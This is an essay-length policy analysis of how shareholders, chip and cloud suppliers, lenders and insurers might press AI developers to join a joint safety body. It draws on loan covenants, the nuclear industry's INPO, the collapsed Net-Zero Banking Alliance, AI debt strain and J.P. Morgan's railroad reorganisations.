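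The 2022 study raises serious doubt about the airline result, because the effect of an ownership measure should come from ownership itself. If its conclusion is right, the best-known evidence that common owners soften competition gives little reason to expect them to restrain AI developers. If the 2018 study is right, *w* is above zero in at least one industry, but the same influence that discourages a reckless race may also raise prices. Neither study includes a case of investors asking companies to reduce a shared danger.

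### Suppliers that invest

Cloud and chip companies are common owners with large stakes. Outlook Business reports that Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in the 2026 round, while Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, as has Microsoft. The objection about small stakes does not apply to these cloud and chip companies. Some have also guaranteed developers' leases, which increases their potential losses.

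Shareholders that supply computing can offer or withhold it as well as money. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A supplier could add a safety condition to a deal like this, for example by reserving its newest chips for developers that had passed a joint body's tests, or by giving the body's members priority when chips are scarce.

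Existing contracts leave less room. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, regardless of how much computing it uses. A supplier that cut off a customer would risk a lawsuit and lose that income. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, so one alone probably could not stop its work, and a joint refusal to supply it would create antitrust problems. Amazon and Google also help sell its models. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms.

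Suppliers also earn more when developers build faster. Suppose, extending the six-firm example, that a supplier owns 10% of each firm. When one firm delays, the supplier's combined stakes gain $7 million. If the supplier makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells, a $14 million drop in sales from the delay would cancel that gain. With a larger drop, it would oppose the delay despite owning part of every firm. Suppliers can more easily support a joint testing body, since tests use computing and need not slow sales.

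Google and some other suppliers compete with the developers they finance. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing or in access to computing. Such a supplier could therefore use a safety condition to hold back a rival. To prevent this, an independent body would need to write the tests, and the supplier would have to meet the same condition for its own models.

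### Whether investors have asked for a joint body

As of early December 2026, no investor appears to have publicly made its funding or vote conditional on a developer joining a joint safety body. Private agreements could contain such a condition, since companies rarely publish the terms of their funding rounds. But a secret condition does little to persuade other developers to join.

In the closest public examples, shareholders have asked for less. At Apple and Netflix, they asked for reports. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, asked companies in its 2023 expectations for responsible AI for board oversight, transparency and good risk management, which each company can provide separately. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum while it was OpenAI's main investor, and Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, belong to it alongside Anthropic.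 But all three joined as AI developers themselves, and there is no public sign that they used their investments to get any other company to join.

OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum and are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so asking them to join a body would achieve little. Investors could more usefully ask them to accept binding duties to the authority, such as letting it choose their auditors and publishing the results. For Meta and SpaceX, joining the authority would itself be a change, but Zuckerberg and Musk can refuse.

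OpenAI's planned listing offers a better opportunity. The company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Before OpenAI publishes it, large funds could each ask the company to include a commitment to independent audits and an explanation of who chooses the auditor. OpenAI could decline, but it would be asking those same funds to buy its shares.

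## Safety conditions in loans and insurance

Founders who can outvote all other shareholders still have to keep their company's promises to lenders and insurers. Those promises could include joining a shared safety body and staying in it. Lenders already use conditions of this kind to protect their money, so the idea needs no new legal tools. Finding a lender or insurer with enough reason to insist on such a condition is harder.

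### How to write the condition

| Type | When it applies | Who could check | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition before payout | At signing and before each instalment | The joint body, by certifying membership | The lender keeps the money |
| Covenant | Throughout the loan | The joint body, by telling lenders when a member leaves | Time to fix the breach, then a right to demand repayment |
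| Adjustable interest rate | After each audit or yearly review | An auditor whom the borrower did not choose | A higher rate |
| Condition of insurance | At application, renewal and claim | The insurer, by reading the joint body's reports | A higher premium, no renewal or a refused claim |

A condition before payout requires the developer to give the lender a certificate of membership before receiving any money. If the loan pays out in stages, the developer needs a new certificate for each one. The lender loses this leverage after the last instalment. Amazon already finances Anthropic in stages, though for a different purpose. It releases up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

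A covenant lasts as long as the loan. The developer promises to remain a member and to admit the body's auditors, and typically has a month or two to fix any breach. After that, a majority of the lenders could demand immediate repayment. Other loans might fall due too, because many contracts treat a default on one debt as a default on the rest. The penalty is severe for a dispute over membership, and lenders know it could bankrupt the borrower. They would probably waive the breach for a fee, which would earn them money without improving safety.

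A higher interest rate is a more proportionate penalty. In 2017 a group of 16 banks gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line with a rate that depended on its sustainability rating. The Italian utility Enel had to pay 25 basis points more on some of its bonds after missing an emissions target for 2023. Lenders could tie interest rates to AI safety in the same way. But a developer that pays more whenever it reports an accident will report fewer accidents, and one that pays more for failing a test will press the joint body to write easier tests. Lenders would do better to raise the rate when a developer refuses an audit or leaves the body.

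Insurers usually renew policies every year, so they can regularly check whether a developer still meets their safety conditions. They could also write policies that let them refuse a claim if the developer had quit the joint body, but then an accident's victims might go unpaid. Refusing to renew puts pressure on the developer with less risk to people it has already harmed.

### What 15 basis points would achieve

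In the six-firm example, all six would stay in a full agreement on restraint if leaving cost each of them more than $30 million. Now treat the example's amounts as annual and give each firm $20 billion of debt. If lenders charged a firm that left an extra 15 basis points, or 0.15%, it would pay

0.0015 × $20 billion = $30 million a year.

Any charge above 15 basis points would therefore keep the six together. For other amounts of debt, the break-even charge in basis points is 300 divided by the debt in billions of dollars. That is 60 basis points for a firm that owes $5 billion and 3 for one that owes $100 billion. If only half of a firm's debt carried the clause, the charge on that half would have to double.

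The charge of 15 basis points in the example is small for this market. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, announced a 2026 loan at 5.50 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line with a margin over the benchmark of 0.75 points if it earns an A credit rating and 1.25 points at the lowest investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The difference between those two margins is 50 basis points, more than three times the charge in the example.

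A discount for members would also attract firms that had never joined, but the lender has to pay for it. Suppose a lender loses 60% of its money when a borrower defaults. It breaks even on a discount of 15 basis points if membership reduces the chance of default by 0.25 percentage points a year (0.15 ÷ 0.6). If collateral limits its loss to 20%, membership has to reduce the chance by 0.75 points, so better-protected lenders gain less from offering the discount.

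Competition between lenders is probably the main reason a real lender would not impose the charge. Suppose a firm with five years left on its $20 billion loan can switch to another lender for a one-off cost of 0.5%, or $100 million. If it stayed with its lender, it would pay $150 million in extra interest over those five years, at $30 million a year. Switching lowers the cost of leaving the coalition to $20 million a year, which is not enough to hold the coalition together. Lenders face the same free-riding problem as developers. All of them benefit if the industry avoids a disaster, but one that insists on a safety clause may lose business to another that does not. If lenders agreed to require the clause, they would risk an antitrust case like the one over coal.

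Many lenders can also collect from a third party if a developer fails. Broadcom, for example, guarantees part of the debt that finances the chips it supplies for Anthropic, so the lenders have reason to care more about Broadcom's finances than about Anthropic's safety tests.

Some ordinary loan terms discourage caution. One CoreWeave loan requires a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35, according to Boardroom Alpha, so the borrower must have $1.35 of available cash for every dollar of debt payments due. A developer with the same covenant and $3 billion in annual debt payments would need $4.05 billion. If delaying a release cut its cash from $4.2 billion to $4 billion, it would breach the covenant even though it could still pay its lenders in full.

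Anthropic has a contract with a similar effect. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which cites *Fortune*, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, rising to 13% if it misses certain revenue conditions. If delaying a model caused Anthropic to miss those conditions, the extra four percentage points on $20 billion of notes would cost it $800 million a year, almost 27 times the $30 million charge for leaving the coalition.

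### Do AI loans contain safety terms today?

Companies have disclosed loan terms that depend on cash flow, revenue, credit ratings and computing capacity. None of the publicly described terms appears to require safety tests or membership of a joint body, though most full contracts are private and some could contain a safety clause. Loan contracts also commonly require borrowers to obey the law, so a serious breach of California's SB 53 might also breach the loan contract. But this would only add a penalty for breaking rules the developer already has to follow.

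Lenders have sometimes struggled to obtain much more basic information. In June 2026, some lenders considering $4.6 billion of debt without a Broadcom guarantee said Anthropic had not given them a detailed look at its finances. Such disclosure is standard, and some lenders declined the deal, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Lenders that could not get detailed financial information were unlikely to get an unpublished safety audit. They may now have more bargaining power, because lenders became choosier in the autumn as AI credit tightened.

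Financiers have mostly used their bargaining power to ask about things other than AI safety. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* drew on conversations with more than 30 bankers, investors and others involved in financing data centres. Their main concern was that customers could cancel contracts if construction ran late, and one hedge fund rejected a deal because the customer could withdraw after a delay of just over three months. Others worried about access to power, remote sites that would be hard to reuse, and how much debt depended on the same few companies. The article reported no concerns about the safety of AI models. One likely reason is that these financiers lend against buildings and chips, which keep some value if a developer's model proves unsafe.

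Lawyers give similar warnings. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) points to waits of two to six years for a grid connection and to the gap between spending money and earning it back.

Some financiers see safety rules as a risk. The Information reported from a conference that Jim Prusko of Magnetar, an investment firm and major backer of CoreWeave, named AI regulation and political opposition to data centres as threats to the American building programme. Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, said that investors had examined data-centre loans more closely since the Democrats won Congress because they feared new rules. Banks had already been selling such loans for months before the election, so it does not explain all of their caution.

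A lender with these worries might support a joint body that made a strict law less likely, but would have less reason to support one that could hold back the release of a model whose sales were supposed to repay the loan.

### The nuclear operators' institute and its insurer

The American nuclear industry has tied safety reviews to insurance for decades. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they recognised that one company's accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

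According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, visits each plant for a review about every two years. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training, radiation protection and managers' attitudes.

The team gives the plant a written report and a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a safety margin much smaller than it should be). The utility's chief executive learns the rating in private. The utility then commits to specific corrections, and later teams check whether those corrections worked.

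In 2007 INPO had about 360 staff, many of them on loan from the industry, and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member had. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025 was less than 4% of that budget. Utility executives filled every seat on INPO's board, but a more independent panel decided whether to accredit members' training programmes. At most two of the panel's five sitting members could come from utilities.

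If a member ignores its findings, INPO increases the pressure in steps. INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member, which would limit the utility's ability to get insurance. As of 2007, it had never needed to do so.

Suspension is a serious threat because of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. Utilities that belong to both organisations have authorised NEIL to read their review reports at INPO's office and look for problems that might make a plant uninsurable. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the credit-rating agency AM Best as saying that NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. Federal rules generally require the owner of a large reactor to have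 about $1 billion of cover to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident. A utility that NEIL turned away would have few alternatives and might have to stop operating.

A separate federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, deals with harm to the public. If an accident exhausts the first $500 million of liability insurance, the owners of all large reactors contribute to the rest, and each can owe more than $150 million per reactor. Every utility therefore has a financial stake in the others' safety.

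Safety has improved a great deal since INPO was founded. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures. Output partly measures commercial success, but the fall in emergency shutdowns is directly relevant to safety.

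It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and unlike INPO, it can close a plant. Commercial incentives changed as well. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Even INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

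The two bodies also strengthened each other. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not change enough. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. This suggests that peer pressure works better when backed by a regulator that can close plants.

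Both bodies can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's steel lid. INPO responded with recommendations that every US plant carried out, and its teams checked each plant's work.

According to INPO, every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has remained a member throughout. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

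An AI body could copy the visiting teams, the staff on loan and the insurer's access to reports, but it would lack an insurer that developers cannot do without and a regulator that can shut them down. Most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing each other how to run reactors better, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. An AI body should also be cautious about copying the private ratings, which encourage candour but leave the public unable to tell a good member from a bad one.

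### The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with United Nations support, tried to change borrowers' behavior by changing what banks would finance. Its members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members holding more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). It ceased operations on 3 October 2025.

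The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began losing members late in 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The largest American banks left within a few weeks of each other. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Banks in Canada and other countries then left too, including HSBC and Barclays in the summer of 2025.

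The alliance tried to keep its members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). The Dutch bank Triodos, which wanted strict rules, left because a majority had voted to weaken them, its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), explained in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*. The alliance also lost members that found its promises too costly.

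| | INPO | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members' promise | To fix weaknesses in their own plants | To change what they finance |
| Checks | Visiting teams, with reports open to the insurer | Mainly targets that banks set and reported themselves |
| Cost of leaving | Difficulty getting insurance that the law requires | Some bad publicity |
| Government's attitude | The regulator cooperates with it | Some US politicians threatened its members |

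A bank lost little by leaving the alliance, because the alliance's guidance is still free to use and a bank can keep its own climate targets. Staying had become riskier than leaving, since members could face lawsuits and lose customers in states that opposed such policies. Each departure also made the next one less conspicuous.

The banks' promises may have had little effect even while the alliance lasted. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. They found no sign that the committed banks had reduced lending to high-emission sectors by more than the others. The Sierra Club, a campaign group, likewise complains in *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* that banks kept putting money into new fossil-fuel projects.

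An alliance of AI lenders would share most of these weaknesses. It would ask banks to turn away profitable business, have few penalties of its own, and face a US administration that dislikes limits on AI. A single lender can avoid much of the legal and political danger by putting a safety clause in its own contract, but the borrower can then look for another lender.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

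Insurers have recently put more effort into limiting their exposure to AI than into making it safer. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes them by name. After an accident, the insurer and the customer may therefore disagree about whether the policy applies.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability policies. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes injury and damage from the cover for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion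 in 2025 for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn coverage, because an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it, and some insurers, such as AIG, adopt Verisk's standard forms automatically. Few policies seem to include the exclusions so far.

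Insurers that adopt AI exclusions may lose business. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. Marsh's position is unsurprising because it represents the customers who want cover, but it places enough business to make the threat credible.

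Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re, which also insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offer cover backed by the Lloyd's of London market. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and uses audits against it when deciding what to insure. Insurers often use simulations to estimate how frequently a model will make mistakes, so selling a policy can involve something close to an audit.

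This is the closest existing equivalent to the INPO arrangement, but it mainly serves companies that use AI agents or sell products built on them. The policies can also have large gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A frontier developer would find both terms hard to accept because it changes its models often and cannot fully explain how they reach their answers.

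The largest developers want far more cover than these insurers offer. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says they would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits if people think it is scarce, but Anthropic's experience supports him. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout's estimate that commercial insurers would cover about $20 billion for one company is therefore a better guide to what the industry might one day provide than to what a developer can buy now.

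A joint body could help the market grow by giving insurers comparable test results, so that each insurer would not have to build its own tests. Insurers could then offer members a lower premium or a higher limit. This would influence a large developer only if the policy were worth more than the cost of membership, and a $50 million policy is worth very little to a company with more than $100 billion in cash.

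Insurance for directors and officers may be more effective, because it protects the people who decide whether the company joins. David Sacks, who serves on the White House's AI task force, suggested that it could strengthen the September accord. If a company's internal team had reported a safety problem, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover the executives. That would give them a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to keep it out of writing. Insurers could reduce the incentive to avoid written records by refusing cover only when executives had ignored or concealed a report.

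### Why insurers do not price the worst outcomes

An insurer pays no more than the policy limit. If an accident has a yearly probability *p* and causes damage *D*, an insurer with a limit *L* expects to pay *p* × min(*D*, *L*) per year. Here is an invented example with a $50 million limit.

| | Chance each year | Damage | Insurer pays | Insurer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
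| Ordinary error | 5% | $10 million | $10 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $50 million | $50,000 | $100 million |

Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save society an average of $50 million a year but the insurer only $25,000. Halving the chance of ordinary errors would save the insurer $250,000. The insurer will therefore spend most of its testing budget on ordinary errors, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Its premium might accurately reflect the risk on the $50 million it has promised to pay, but give the developer almost no information about the remaining $99.95 billion in losses.

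Insurers have reason to worry about widespread failures because a single flaw in a model used by 1,000 customers with $50 million policies could in theory produce $50 billion in claims. An insurer could demand better testing from the developer, but excluding the risk or selling fewer policies is usually easier, because the insurer controls its own contracts and has little influence over the model.

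Financial incentives disappear when the risk is human extinction. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's bonds and shares would be equally worthless if AI killed everyone. An insurance policy would be worthless too, because no insurer would be left to pay a claim. No amount of interest or premium could compensate a lender or insurer for that risk.

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses from survivable disasters that exceed what private insurers can pay. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants government policies that would build an AI insurance market to speed up the use of AI. Free government cover would make developers less careful, since taxpayers would bear the largest losses.

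The government could instead attach conditions like those in the nuclear industry. It could require developers to buy whatever private insurance is available, share losses beyond that coverage up to a set limit, and accept reviews by a joint body. If each of six developers had to contribute up to $5 billion after an accident at any of them, up to $30 billion would be available for victims, and each developer would have a direct financial reason to read the others' audits. A startup might not be able to pay $5 billion, so the government would have to set contributions by size or require the money in advance. Congress would also have to make participation compulsory, because a careful developer would otherwise have good reason to stay out of a pool that made it pay for careless ones.

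## When debt trouble leads to mergers

Lenders have asked almost nothing of developers on safety, but they could affect how many developers there are. When a borrower cannot repay, its creditors help decide whether it stays independent, closes or is taken over by a richer company.

### How pressure travels from bonds to developers

Large cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, but the cost now exceeds them. By October 2026, AI companies, chipmakers, utilities and others supplying the boom had borrowed nearly $850 billion since January, about four times what the same group borrowed in 2023, according to *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026), an *Economist* article republished by Hindustan Times.

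CoreWeave, a "neocloud" that rents out computing for AI, is the best-known company hurt by investors' doubts. It leases data centres for 15 years or more and sublets them for shorter periods, so it owes rent even if a customer leaves, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. In the third quarter, CoreWeave made $207 million from its operations and paid $846 million in net interest, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

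Investors can insure a bond with a credit default swap, which pays out if the borrower defaults. On 25 November, five years of cover on CoreWeave cost 1,314 basis points, or $131,400 a year for every $1 million of debt. *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German market report, gives the implied chance of default as 68%. If creditors recover a share *R* of their money after a default, the yearly risk of default is roughly the price of cover divided by (1 − *R*). Assuming the usual 40% recovery, that is 0.1314 ÷ 0.6, or about 22% a year. The chance of default over five years is then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.219), or about 67%.

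That figure probably overstates the danger. If creditors recovered only 20%, the same price would imply a default risk of 56%. Sellers of cover also charge extra for taking on the risk, and a few trades can move the price. Users of the betting site Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, though that market may be no more reliable.

| Measure | Earlier | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
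| Yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds | About 9.75% when sold | 17.9% on 25 November |
| Yield on the highest-rated data-centre bonds | Below 5% in January | Close to 7% |
| Average yield on investment-grade technology bonds | About 4.6% a year before | About 6% |
| Yearly cost of insuring $1 million of SoftBank's debt | Under $27,000 in January | $50,100 on 25 November |

The two rows on data-centre and technology bonds come from Bloomberg, which also counted at least 18 data-centre loans and junk bonds with double-digit yields. If the interest rate on $10 billion of debt rises from 5% to 7%, the operator pays an extra $200 million a year.

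Lenders have become more selective but are still lending. In early December CoreWeave completed a $4.35 billion loan at 3 percentage points above a benchmark rate, after investors had offered more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Days earlier, some of its ordinary bonds had yielded about 16.7%. The loan's rate was lower because a separate entity borrowed the money and pledged chips that CoreWeave had installed for Meta, so lenders were relying mainly on Meta's payments, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company needed less than $5 billion of new capital at the parent company to serve its existing 2027 contracts, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027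 Backlog*.

The strain also reaches customers, including AI developers. Agrawal reports that CoreWeave was renting out older chips at 30% to 50% more than under the original contracts and expected to collect $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within weeks. Customers are therefore helping to finance the company they rent from, while developers already have large commitments of their own. In 2026 Anthropic promised about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). If lenders refused to finance an operator's buildings, a developer could lose computing it had planned to use for its next model.

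A developer can also come under pressure when its shareholders have trouble borrowing. SoftBank raised $11 billion of debt at nearly 10% in late September, just before it completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. If lenders turned SoftBank away, OpenAI would have to find another large investor.

A developer's trouble would then affect the lenders. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave* that the company secures its largest loans on particular customers' contracts, including OpenAI's. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, points out that a big customer could cause losses without defaulting. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta, it also lowered its outlook for the debt behind two separate data centres that Meta was renting.

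A crash might help some developers, though. A commenter on the forum essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argued that developers can quickly cut spending on training and research, while cloud companies are stuck with their buildings. Computing would then become cheap for the surviving developers. A developer that had already committed to buying years of computing at today's prices would benefit less.

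### Google's guarantee for Anthropic's Kentucky leases

Operators that cannot borrow cheaply look for another company to guarantee their debt. Nvidia alone has promised to cover as much as $300 billion of debt if customers who borrowed to buy its chips cannot repay. In Kentucky, the data-centre developer TeraWulf is building a campus for Anthropic, which signed a 20-year lease in July 2026. On 4 November TeraWulf announced that Google had signed credit support agreements for the project's debt. The leases should bring in about $19 billion in rent, though the most that Google could have to pay may differ from that figure. CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project* describes the deal as the latest of many such guarantees.

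Google's credit rating is close to the top of the scale, so lenders should charge TeraWulf less. Google may also gain some control over the buildings. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (2026), by the consultant Brinsa, describes a term from the filed agreement. For the first six years of cover, Google cannot walk away from a lease as long as its own AI chips installed there can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would be responsible for the rent on buildings full of Google chips, and would presumably want to use the buildings itself.

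None of this gives Google ownership of Anthropic beyond the non-voting shares it already holds. But as Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and guarantor, Google would be an obvious buyer if Anthropic failed, and it is also one of Anthropic's main competitors.

### What creditors can do with a borrower in distress

Suppose a developer owes lenders $50 billion and cannot make its next payment. All the figures are invented.

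| Lenders' choice | What happens | Lenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the loan | They wait two years, with equal chances of getting $50 billion or $15 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Seize assets | They sell the chips and buildings quickly | $20 billion |
| Find a guarantor | A richer company promises to pay, probably in return for shares or computing | Up to $50 billion |
| Sell to a newcomer | A company with no AI models of its own takes over the business | $36 billion |
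| Sell to a rival | Another developer takes over the business | $42 billion |

Lenders do best with a guarantor, but a company may refuse to guarantee a debt this risky. Selling to a rival is then the most attractive option. A rival can pay more than a newcomer because it can merge the two companies' research and computing. It would also have one fewer competitor, so part of the extra $6 billion may come from charging customers higher prices.

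Lenders can refuse to give a developer more time to repay until its directors look for a buyer, though they cannot order a merger outright. In an American bankruptcy, lenders also vote on the reorganisation plan. If the court sells their collateral, they can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. They could also cancel some of the debt in return for shares, which would keep the developer independent but make the lenders its owners.

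Lenders that seize chips risk being unable to resell them for much. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. He expects lenders to recover more from sites that already have electricity than from the chips inside them. CoreWeave has reported higher rents, which suggests that chips have held their value better in 2026. In a crash, though, many lenders would be selling at the same time, which could lower prices.

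Forecasters expect this process to reach the neoclouds first. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports a prediction by the research company Gartner that a shortage of revenue will force over 80% of them to stop operating independently. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX is a possible buyer, predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation". Mergers among neoclouds could make other AI developers more dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing and also build models, even though the number of developers would not fall.

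### J.P. Morgan and the railroads

American railroads borrowed heavily to build lines that often competed with one another, and then a financial panic in 1893 cut their traffic. By mid-1894, companies with about a quarter of the country's track were in receivership, in which a court appointed someone to keep an insolvent railroad running and stopped creditors from seizing its locomotives.

The banker J. Pierpont Morgan had sold railroad bonds to investors in New York and London, and wanted them to get their money back. His firm reorganised several of the largest systems, including the Southern, the Erie and the Northern Pacific. E. G. Campbell described the method in *The Reorganization of the American Railroad System, 1893–1900* (1938). It usually went like this:

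1. Bondholders and shareholders handed their securities to a committee that negotiated for all of them.
2. The committee estimated what the railroad could earn in a bad year and cut its interest bill to less than that. Bondholders received new bonds that paid less, along with preferred shares as compensation.
3. Shareholders paid in cash if they wanted to keep a stake.
4. The court auctioned the railroad, and the committee bought it for a new company. Few others could afford to bid.
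5. Morgan and a few associates held the votes of the new shares in a trust, often for about five years, and chose the directors.

An invented railroad has $200 million of bonds paying 5%, so it owes $10 million a year in interest. In a bad year it earns only $6 million and cannot pay. The committee replaces the bonds with $140 million of new ones paying 4%, which cost $5.6 million a year. The preferred shares pay dividends only when the railroad can afford them. The railroad can now pay its interest even in a bad year, and its bankers control it.

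Morgan also used reorganisations to combine companies. In 1894 his firm put several insolvent lines together as the Southern Railway, with about 4,400 miles of track. Many railroad bankers thought competition had caused the bankruptcies, because rivals had built too much track and then cut their rates to fill the trains.

In 1895 the Great Northern offered to guarantee the bonds of its competitor, the Northern Pacific, after a reorganisation, in return for half the reorganised company's shares. This plan was much like a modern backstop. A Minnesota law barred railroads from combining with parallel lines, and the Supreme Court stopped the deal in *Pearsall v. Great Northern* (1896). James J. Hill, who ran the Great Northern, and his associates then bought Northern Pacific shares for themselves. In 1901 Hill and Morgan placed both railroads under one holding company, Northern Securities. The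 federal government sued, and in 1904, more than ten years after the Northern Pacific's bankruptcy, the Supreme Court broke up the holding company by five votes to four.

The law may also have encouraged mergers. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act prohibited competing railroads from agreeing on rates, even reasonable ones. In *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (1985), George Bittlingmayer argued that such rulings pushed companies in many industries to merge, because the courts were stricter about agreements between rivals than about mergers. AI developers face a milder version of the same problem. Two independent companies take a legal risk if they agree to delay their models, but a single company that owned both could delay them whenever it liked.

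Congress eventually closed some of these routes. The Clayton Act of 1914 restricted mergers and stopped competitors from sharing directors. Reforms in the 1930s gave courts and regulators more control over reorganisations and bankers less, as David Skeel recounts in *Debt's Dominion* (2001).

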